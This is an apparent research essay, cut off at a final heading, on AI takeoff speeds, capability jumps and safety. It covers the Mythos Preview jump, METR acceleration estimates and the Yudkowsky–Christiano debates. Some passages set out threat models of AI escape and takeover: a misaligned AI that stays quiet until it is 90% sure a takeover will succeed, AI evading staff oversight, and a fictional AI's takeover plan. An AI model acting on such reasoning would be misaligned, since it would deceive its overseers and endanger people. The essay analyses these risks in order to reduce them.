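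Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. One is experience with earlier models. Another is an assessment of the models themselves, so the argument doesn't depend on past experience alone. Anthropic also says that its analysis is limited by the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale.

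People can guard against complacency by asking what a small failure would have done in a stronger model. Anthropic did this with the errors it found in its own safety processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that they didn't pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that the same standard of work would be insufficient for much stronger models. Incidents can also increase a company's stated concern. Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for raising its risk rating in August.

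A jump would avoid the numbing effect of small incidents only by removing those incidents altogether. Relying on the first large accident to shock governments into action could work only if the accident frightened everyone and was still survivable.

### A dangerous middle range

Some levels of capability may be more dangerous than those above them. The safety tax is the investment in safety that developers need to stay safe at a given level. There is a reasonable case that this tax is low for early AGI, peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then falls.

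An AI about as intelligent as people would struggle to build an independent power base. If it escaped, it would need enormous computing power to compete with the leading AI companies, and assembling that in secret would be hard. If it stayed inside a company and tried to steer the company's research, staff could look for signs of this and would control the hardware. A moderately superintelligent system would have fewer of these limits.

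Safety research might also fall furthest behind in the middle range of capability. AI may automate capabilities research to a superhuman level before it can do the same for safety research, because capabilities work is easier to score and safety work may need a kind of philosophical judgment. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, it may be able to automate both, and researchers may have found ways to build minds that need little supervision.

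If the middle range is the most dangerous, a developer might do better to jump over it. Suppose that range lies between 160 and 170 on the invented index, and keep the earlier illustrative assumptions of a fixed risk of 0.1 percentage points per model and harm that grows with the square of step size. One jump across the range then carries a risk of 1.7%. Four ordinary steps carry 0.8% in total, but a developer taking them also spends a quarter with each of three models inside the range. The jump is safer if each of those quarters adds more than 0.3 percentage points of risk.

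But that calculation assumes that 170 is a safe level to reach. The case for a falling safety tax depends largely on work that people and moderately superintelligent systems do as capability gradually increases, including developing general theories of alignment and practicing with dangerous models. A developer that jumps to 170 arrives without that work, so it may face a much higher safety tax there than one that took small steps.

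The safety tax may also fail to fall on its own. In a discussion of the idea, one critic gave only a 30–40% chance that an aligned superintelligence would by default be philosophically competent enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. If this is right, jumping past the middle range could leave a developer in just as much danger. Preparing early for the middle range would be more useful, by speeding up AI applications that help with safety and arranging in advance for developers to accept a high safety tax together.

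### More developers in the race

Slow, smooth progress gives competitors time to catch up. More companies then reach dangerous levels of capability, and each has less room to be careful.

How much an extra developer matters depends on how safe each one is. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, with only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. The first such AI decides what happens to the world. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to an already high risk. But if each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from two to three raises the total risk by half, from about 2% to about 3%. The increase is smaller if they all use similar technology and share the same flaws.

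Competition can also make safety worse suddenly, even when capability grows smoothly. According to Williams and colleagues, a single company that abandons its safeguards could lead many others to weaken theirs at once. OpenAI's framework would let it weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, but only if it announced the change, judged that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than that competitor. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on how low the least careful company sets its own.

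The argument depends more on slowness and openness than on step size. A company that jumps after two years without a new model gives its competitors as much time to catch up as one that improves gradually over the same two years. Publicly released steps do show competitors which methods and products work. But if everyone expects one jump to decide who wins, they also have a strong reason to make that jump first.

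### Losing influence without a jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose control of society even if no AI system tries to seize it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both some reason to look after people. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to fear from a general strike.

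*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how they expect this to happen. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material increasingly shapes what people believe and value, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy could govern effectively without democratic participation. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in the others more likely, until people can no longer reverse the process.

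Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers after its competitors have replaced theirs with AI may go bankrupt, so its owners may contribute to the trend even if they dislike it. Aligning each model with its user's wishes might not stop this trend, because those wishes drive it.

Jedlička objects that such accounts describe a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. The accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret events and act on their expectations, which can change the outcome. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Workers, voters and governments could organise against AI long before they became powerless. Jedlička thinks the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly, and that the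 expectation of very powerful AI might cause a major social upheaval before the AI arrives.

Conflict and resistance could interrupt gradual disempowerment, so it isn't inevitable, but they give little reason to feel safe. Conflict could slow the spread of AI, or it could push rival governments to hand over more military decisions to it. Resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, such as their labor. A strike by half the workforce can force a government to negotiate, but if AI had replaced all but 2% of workers, those remaining probably couldn't do the same. People would therefore have to object early, when each new use of AI still looked fairly harmless.

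Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations but could return to human schedulers next week has given up little. If nobody there has done the job for ten years, the hospital has given up much more, even if its written rules still allow staff to overrule the AI.

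Some people who expect a sudden takeover worry that this argument could lead the public to picture AI risk only as a slow decline, assume there will be time to work things out, and so tolerate further development.

### Safeguards that improve too slowly

If capability grows faster than safeguards, the gap between them widens however smooth the curve is. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap as

G(t) = capability(t) − capacity for control(t)

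The capacity for control is the ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, limit and stop AI systems. The gap grows whenever AI capability rises faster than this capacity.

Safeguards may still be adequate when capability is growing faster than they are, because they may have started with room to spare. Suppose the strongest model scores 150 and current safeguards could handle a model at 155. If capability rises by ten points a year and the safeguards' limit rises by eight, the margin shrinks by two points a year, and the safeguards remain adequate for two and a half years. If they could handle only 145 at the start, they would already be inadequate, and would remain so even if they improved as fast as capability.

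In this example, a developer that jumped to 170 after two years would have safeguards good enough for 171, just like a developer that got there in small steps. The jump is riskier than small steps if safeguards improve more slowly without in-between models to study. At five points a year, safeguards would reach only 165, which is too low for a model at 170.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards need to improve faster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that safety scores on cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion gradually declined in newer models. These scores measure the models, not all the safeguards around them. But in April 2026, Anthropic also concluded that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep risk low.

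### Which arguments favour a jump?

A jump would not solve the problem of slow safeguards or gradual disempowerment. The developer would still have a model that its safeguards couldn't handle, and employers would still have strong reasons to replace people with it. These arguments show only that small steps are not enough to ensure safety.

Small steps can be more dangerous than a jump if developers compare each model only with the last, because an increase that would cause alarm in one step can go unnoticed over twenty. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would largely solve this, and developers would keep the chance to learn from intermediate models, which a jump gives up. Small steps can also mean more time in a dangerous middle range of capability, and training each extra model carries a fixed risk. These two problems are harder to fix, and either can favour a jump if developers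 learn little on the way. Errors that build up over many handovers do not favour a jump on their own.

Familiarity and racing could each make small steps more or less dangerous than a jump. Familiarity makes small steps worse if people stop responding to incidents they could not have ignored after a jump, but nobody has shown that this usually happens. Racing depends mainly on how long progress takes and how much competitors can see, so a company would do little to avoid it just by taking larger steps.

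## How large have the jumps in AI been?

Large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. AI Impacts spent years looking for them, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives, the strength of chess programs and the price of books. Ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend and each brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the atomic bomb. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Five more events brought clear jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress.

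About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of their trends in the hope of finding a jump. Only 1.4% of new data points were large jumps, but they accounted for about 14% of all progress. Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in labelling images. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

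Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that AI capability will rise smoothly with its inputs, citing evidence from both technology in general and AI itself. The historical record doesn't quite test that assumption, because AI Impacts plotted progress against time rather than inputs. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so the bomb was probably a smaller jump relative to effort than relative to time. This supports DeepMind's assumption, but many of the historical trends had decades or centuries to settle into a normal pace, while today's kind of AI model has had only a few years.

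Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors from around 30 kelvin to over 90, and by the next year the record was about 125. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

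### How a measure can create a jump

Some jumps come from what people choose to measure. Planes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped in a single day even though planes had improved gradually for sixteen years. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous jump for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner.

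AI tests can do the same thing. Suppose a task needs twenty correct steps in a row, and a model's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the 20-step task | Longest task with at least even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |

Accuracy rises by five percentage points and then by four, which looks like steady or even slowing progress, but success on the whole task rises by 24 points and then by 46. Someone who tested only the whole task might conclude that the last model had suddenly gained a new ability.

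*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities that were absent in small models and present in larger ones, such as adding three-digit numbers. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that most of them were products of the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed cases appeared under two scoring methods that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores for the same models rose smoothly with model size.

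Later work partly supported both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that, even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model's error at predicting text falls below a certain level.

Safety work needs both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores. A developer that tracks accuracy on each step is more likely to see a new ability coming and be ready when the model starts finishing whole tasks. But an attacker who gets nineteen of twenty steps right usually hasn't broken in. If getting the twentieth step right turns a failed attack into a successful one, the harm to the victim jumps even if the model improved smoothly.

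### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first shared only with selected partners, is the best recent candidate for a jump. It scored about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the capability index, but that figure is less certain than it looks.

Anthropic built its index from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for a change of pace, it fitted one straight line to the index scores of its best models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

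The steepest estimate depends heavily on two dates: February 5, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and April 7, when it announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the slope would have risen by a factor of roughly 2.9 instead of 4.3, even though the gap between the two models' scores would have been the same. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, scored close to the old trend. For both reasons, 67 points a year is a poor estimate of Anthropic's new pace.

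The score is also uncertain. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely and its score had large error bars. Anthropic said the greatest uncertainty came from the choice of tests, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look better or worse. Anthropic also removed groups of tests and models to see how much the result depended on them, and found the change in slope relatively stable.

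Time horizon estimates were no more precise. METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives estimates of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the model anywhere from about two months behind the trend to nearly two years ahead.

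The size of a jump also depends on whose trend it is measured against. Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, noted that Mythos Preview looks like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's version of the index, although it can look on trend in another chart. A reader pointed out that both charts use Anthropic's data. For the second chart, the technologist Ramez Naam had converted the scores to the public scale so that he could include models from OpenAI and Google. The conversion is uncertain because few tests and models connect Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones. Still, a model can be a jump for its own company and an ordinary advance for the industry if a rival was already ahead.

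The evidence for a jump is firmer for cyberattack skills. Epoch AI based its estimate of a seven-month lead on about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well models can build working attacks from known software flaws. The 90% confidence interval was 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The difference was easy to miss on older tests, where both models scored near the maximum, but became clear on newer, harder ones.

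The effects outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious software flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws also rose sharply, so these figures are poor evidence of how much the model itself had improved.

### What caused it?

Size probably played a part in Mythos Preview's jump. It was the first of a new class of models, reportedly larger than the Opus models that had previously been Anthropic's biggest. This would help to explain why Opus 4.7, which belonged to the smaller class, fell back towards the old trend so soon afterwards.

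But a larger model doesn't explain everything. METR later examined Anthropic's internal records and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the company's acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Discussing METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggested a way to reconcile this with the two models' scores. Mythos Preview may have used about as much computation as the earlier trend predicted, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have used much less. Better training methods would then have raised Mythos Preview's score above the trend, while using less computation would have brought Opus 4.7's score back down to it.

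Anthropic credited the advances to human researchers. It interviewed the people who had made the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. These interviews were its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could support least in public, because the details would have helped competitors. It gave external reviewers more information than it published.

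Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power for experiments, so overall progress doesn't speed up as much as individual tasks do. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, this implies that the fourfold gain made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Staff had also credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When Anthropic looked into them, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that sometimes the model had just carried out a human's plan reliably.

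In any case, help from Mythos Preview itself couldn't have produced the jump to Mythos Preview. Any such effect would show up in later models.

The choice of tests may have exaggerated the jump, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because Epoch AI also found a large gain using a different collection of tests. The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model and improved its methods at about the same time. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, so they can't judge how easily Anthropic could have forecast the jump.

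### Progress at twice the speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

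On Anthropic's capability index, the rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too large. It may also tune its models less closely to public tests than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies would understate its gains.

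METR also acknowledged that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and not to the messier work that makes up most jobs. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached them.

Progress can double in speed without a jump, and some of Anthropic's recent steps do seem to have been small. Two of the unreleased models in METR's chart share dates with public models, and dprkay estimated that the gap within each pair was only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new speed. But if a developer needs six months to adjust its safeguards, its models will now advance in that time by about as much as they used to in a year.

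Jumps are hard to tell apart from changes in speed. A single jump partway through a year of data makes a straight line fitted to that year steeper, even if progress was just as slow before and after the jump. In dprkay's view, METR's figures rule out a jump as the whole explanation, but they fit quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That estimate rises to 1.69 times if the model is assumed to have taken ten weeks to start affecting Anthropic's research. So if there was a jump, the lasting change in speed may be somewhat less than a doubling. There are few data points and their error bars are wide, so the numbers in both accounts could be wrong even if progress did speed up.

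The acceleration may also be less new than it appears. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the industry's best scores had already started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI was responsible for that change, which came with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Because each company had doubled its speed once, at different times, the frontier was not moving four times as fast as before. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI.

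Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this story. It compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. METR favours a different explanation for Anthropic's recent progress. It guesses that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of that progress, but considers this judgment very uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025.

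These questions may become harder to answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Are the steps getting larger?

Evan Hubinger and a critic disagreed about whether the gaps between successive models are growing. If they are, it will get harder to use each model to check the next. Hubinger pointed to time horizons, which grow exponentially, so each new model adds more hours than the last one did. His critic pointed to capability indices, where scores rise roughly linearly, so the gaps stay about the same.

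A steady rise in index points means exponential growth in time horizons, so the two graphs mostly show the same progress in different units, and neither is evidence against the other.

We compare three models with time horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. We assume that five index points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, and that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon.

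| Unit | First step | Second step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time added to the horizon | 27 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Points on the index | 17 | 17 |
| Success on a ten-minute task | up 52 percentage points | up 22 percentage points |
| Success on a two-hour task | up 18 percentage points | up 51 percentage points |

All four rows describe the same three models. Measured in minutes, the second step is ten times as large as the first, but on the index the two steps are equal. On the ten-minute task, the second step is less than half as large as the first, because the middle model already succeeds three times out of four. On the two-hour task, the second step is nearly three times as large.

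A tenfold increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measured by difficulty, the second step in the table is even larger.

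For safety, the best unit for measuring jumps depends on the danger. If the danger is an attack that takes a skilled person two hours, developers should track how often models complete attacks of that length. They would see a modest step followed by a very large one, a difference the index would not have shown. For a danger that depends on ten-minute tasks, most of the increase would already have come at the first step.

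Hubinger wants to know whether an older model can still supervise a newer one, which requires another measure. A developer could test this by having each new model hide mistakes in its work and counting how many its predecessor finds. If predecessors kept finding nine out of ten, the gap that matters for oversight would be stable, even if time horizons doubled with every release. If the share fell to six in ten while the index rose by its usual few points, the steps would be getting more dangerous even though they were no larger on the index.

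## Does the argument favour a slow takeoff?

The argument for small steps is partly an argument for a slow takeoff, because people need time to learn from each model. But small steps can follow one another very quickly, and much of the takeoff debate has not been about step size.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself to do so explosively, an idea that became known as "foom". An AI that improves itself also gets better at making the next improvement, whereas human researchers don't get smarter when they improve an AI. Yudkowsky thought this process would either fizzle out or explode, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, with none getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

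*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI takeoff to nuclear fission. Each neutron in a pile of uranium produces an average number of new neutrons, and adding uranium raises that average smoothly. The reaction dies out if the average is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations if it is 1.01. A gradual change in the cause can therefore have a sudden effect.

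Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In Bostrom's picture, progress speeds up when AI reaches human level and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself.

### Why a slow takeoff means larger effects earlier

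Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected that someone would first build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI, and that this version would already transform the world.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of world output. That requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would feel extremely fast. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, the world of 2034 could look fairly ordinary in a fast takeoff, whereas in a slow one weaker AI would already have transformed the economy. Weaker AI would also speed up research, so superintelligence might arrive sooner than if the earlier systems had been useless.

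In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to this framing because the date of superintelligence isn't fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to be further from today (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but not that a system with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are very like ours but who can't build spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers deliberately try to make AI useful. That is a good reason to expect a smoother path for AI, but Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that small changes in design can produce many new abilities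 at once. He also expected regulation to limit the economic effects of weaker AI. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much if approval takes months.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could settle this by argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, who favoured a slow takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

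Even if a four-year doubling of world output had begun in November 2026, it would not finish until 2030. If AI made output double within a single year before then, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition, however small the steps in AI capability.

### Four kinds of takeoff

A continuous takeoff could still be fast. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his model's median estimate of the time between them was three years. If each new model used twice the effective compute of the last, developers would need 13 or 14 models to get there, or about one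 every twelve weeks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson's framework assumes capability rises continuously with computing power and better algorithms. We therefore can't use the framework to predict whether jumps will happen, but it does show that a takeoff without them could still be over in a few years.

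| Takeoff | Example | Learning from mistakes | Checking the next model | Adaptation by society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small steps, slow | Models improve a little every few months for a decade | People see early failures and have time to fix the causes | The previous model is close behind | People get used to each level before the next |
| Small steps, fast | AI researchers produce a slightly better model every week | Failures appear early, but AI has to do most of the repairs | The previous model is close behind but has only days | Very little |
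| Large steps, slow | A company trains nothing for five years, then builds one enormous model | People have plenty of time but only weak models to study | The previous model is far behind | People can make general preparations, such as backups |
| Large steps, fast | A new kind of AI goes from obscurity to superintelligence in months | People have little time and little relevant evidence | The previous model is far behind | Very little |

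People often treat better supervision of AI models and more time for society to adapt as one benefit, but they are separate when progress comes in small, fast steps. A plan in which each model supervises the next could still work in a very fast takeoff, as long as the capability gaps between models stay small and the supervising models work quickly. Hospitals and legislatures can't speed up in the same way, so the strongest reason for a slow takeoff is to give society time to adapt, and the weakest is to help one model check another.

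A slow takeoff also has a disadvantage. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoffs are more likely to go well but not clearly safer in every respect. If one aligned AI gets far ahead, it may only have to stop people from building a dangerous rival. In a slow takeoff, an aligned AI may have to compete with misaligned AIs that are already in use and nearly as capable. If making an AI safer also makes it less capable, that competition will be harder to win. Christiano accepted that some safety plans work only if takeoff is fast and others only if it is slow.

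OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted AGI to come soon and then take off slowly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many at OpenAI considered this the safest combination. Coordination seemed easier on a short timeline, which would also leave less of a compute overhang (unused computing power that could produce a sudden gain). A slow takeoff would give people time to solve safety problems by experiment.

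*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two writers could find for this view, although neither was fully convinced. Much of that case depends on the claim that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers would have very powerful systems to study. One commenter guessed that delaying AI by six months now would mean losing three months during takeoff. If so, the delay is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought it was worth ten months now. Nobody has measured the ratio, and Altman's preference could be reasonable if it is ten but a mistake if it is one. By late 2026, AGI seemed likely to come soon, but a slow takeoff looked much less certain.

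### Does catastrophe require a jump?

Yudkowsky has long expected jumps, but his case may not depend on them. One person who explained his views said the crux is how capable AI becomes and how quickly, in absolute terms. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky put substantial probability, though not certainty, on AGI becoming vastly more powerful within a year.

In the 2021 discussion, he also argued that a smooth rise in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour, because a misaligned AI would do nothing suspicious until it was certain it could hide its actions.

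A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose that, to a misaligned AI, a failed takeover would be nine times as bad as a successful one would be good. If p is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile only if

p > 9 × (1 − p)

or p > 0.9. At 89% it waits, and at 91% it attacks, although its abilities have hardly changed.

*More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, argued that their conclusion does need a radical discontinuity. Collier thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it had already spent years there. Collier complained that the book barely defends fast takeoff. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of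 the review, said that his arguments didn't depend on fast takeoff.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He noted that continuous progress can still be fast. As an example, he cited *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that extended existing trends and ended up with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He also thought that people would have only one critical try, however much they had learned beforehand.

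The book's own takeover story partly supports Harms. A commenter on *More Was Possible* noted that Sable, the fictional AI, considers improving itself explosively but decides that it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

In reply to Harms, Collier conceded that the review's wording was too extreme when it treated an intelligence explosion as essential. But Collier still saw a radical break in the story, because Sable develops overnight a desire to escape and the ability to carry out a takeover plan. One reader disputed this, saying that earlier versions of Sable had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them.

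Collier also doubted that there is one level of intelligence at which AI can take over the world. A plan that relied on new biology, for example, might fail without many slow experiments. AI could then beat human experts across a wide range of capability levels without being able to overthrow humanity alone, and the outcome would depend on how people responded. This is a strong objection to treating takeover as a single threshold, although many cooperating AIs might cross that range sooner than a single AI would.

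The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised the book for skipping the same period. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he says the book goes straight from current models to strong superintelligence, leaving out the stage when AI workers could help align their successors.

Collier's strongest point is that anyone who thinks extinction is almost inevitable has to explain why nothing people learn from slightly weaker AIs will be enough to prevent it. A jump in capability would explain it, and so would models that hide their aims very well. But the risk of catastrophe could be 20% without either, if developers sometimes failed to act on what they had seen, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

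### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, still expects "foom", a sudden takeoff to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different, much more efficient kind of AI that works more like the human brain.

His main evidence is that one brain design, simple enough for its instructions to fit in the human genome, has let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks most of this ability comes from a learning method in the cortex that nobody yet understands. An AI built on the same principles might need only about one gaming graphics card to train to human level.

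Byrnes thinks getting this AI from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He estimates that *AI 2027* assumed millions. Language models reach useful levels quickly by imitating human writing, but he expects human knowledge to limit them. The new AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work.

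In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes's takeoff is fast because recalcitrance is low, so it doesn't depend on AI taking over the research. *AI 2027* expects recalcitrance to be high and rising, but research effort to rise even faster. Byrnes thinks the whole takeoff would last two years or less, and doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run. He doubts that splitting it into three or even five stages would help, because at least one stage would probably produce an AI powerful enough to overwhelm everything that came before it.

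Gradualists ask why nobody has already found something so valuable. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as simple ideas that people could have had much earlier. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* raised a better objection, that an incomplete version would come first. That version might be useful alongside language models, and its gains would then add to the existing trend.

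Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that lets early versions do impressive things but keeps them short of superintelligence during years of further work. He can't think of one. Critics suggest he underestimates how much detail the brain's method contains, which could be such a bottleneck. Another critic observes that several rival designs perform about as well as the standard one for language models, so most gains may come from scale. But all those designs may share a weakness that the brain doesn't have.

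The case for this particular jump rests mainly on Byrnes's intuition about how simple intelligence is. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and the evidence from 2026 counts against that. If language models are now speeding up AI research substantially, they could help researchers find his new kind of AI sooner, supposing it exists.

### When small steps come too fast

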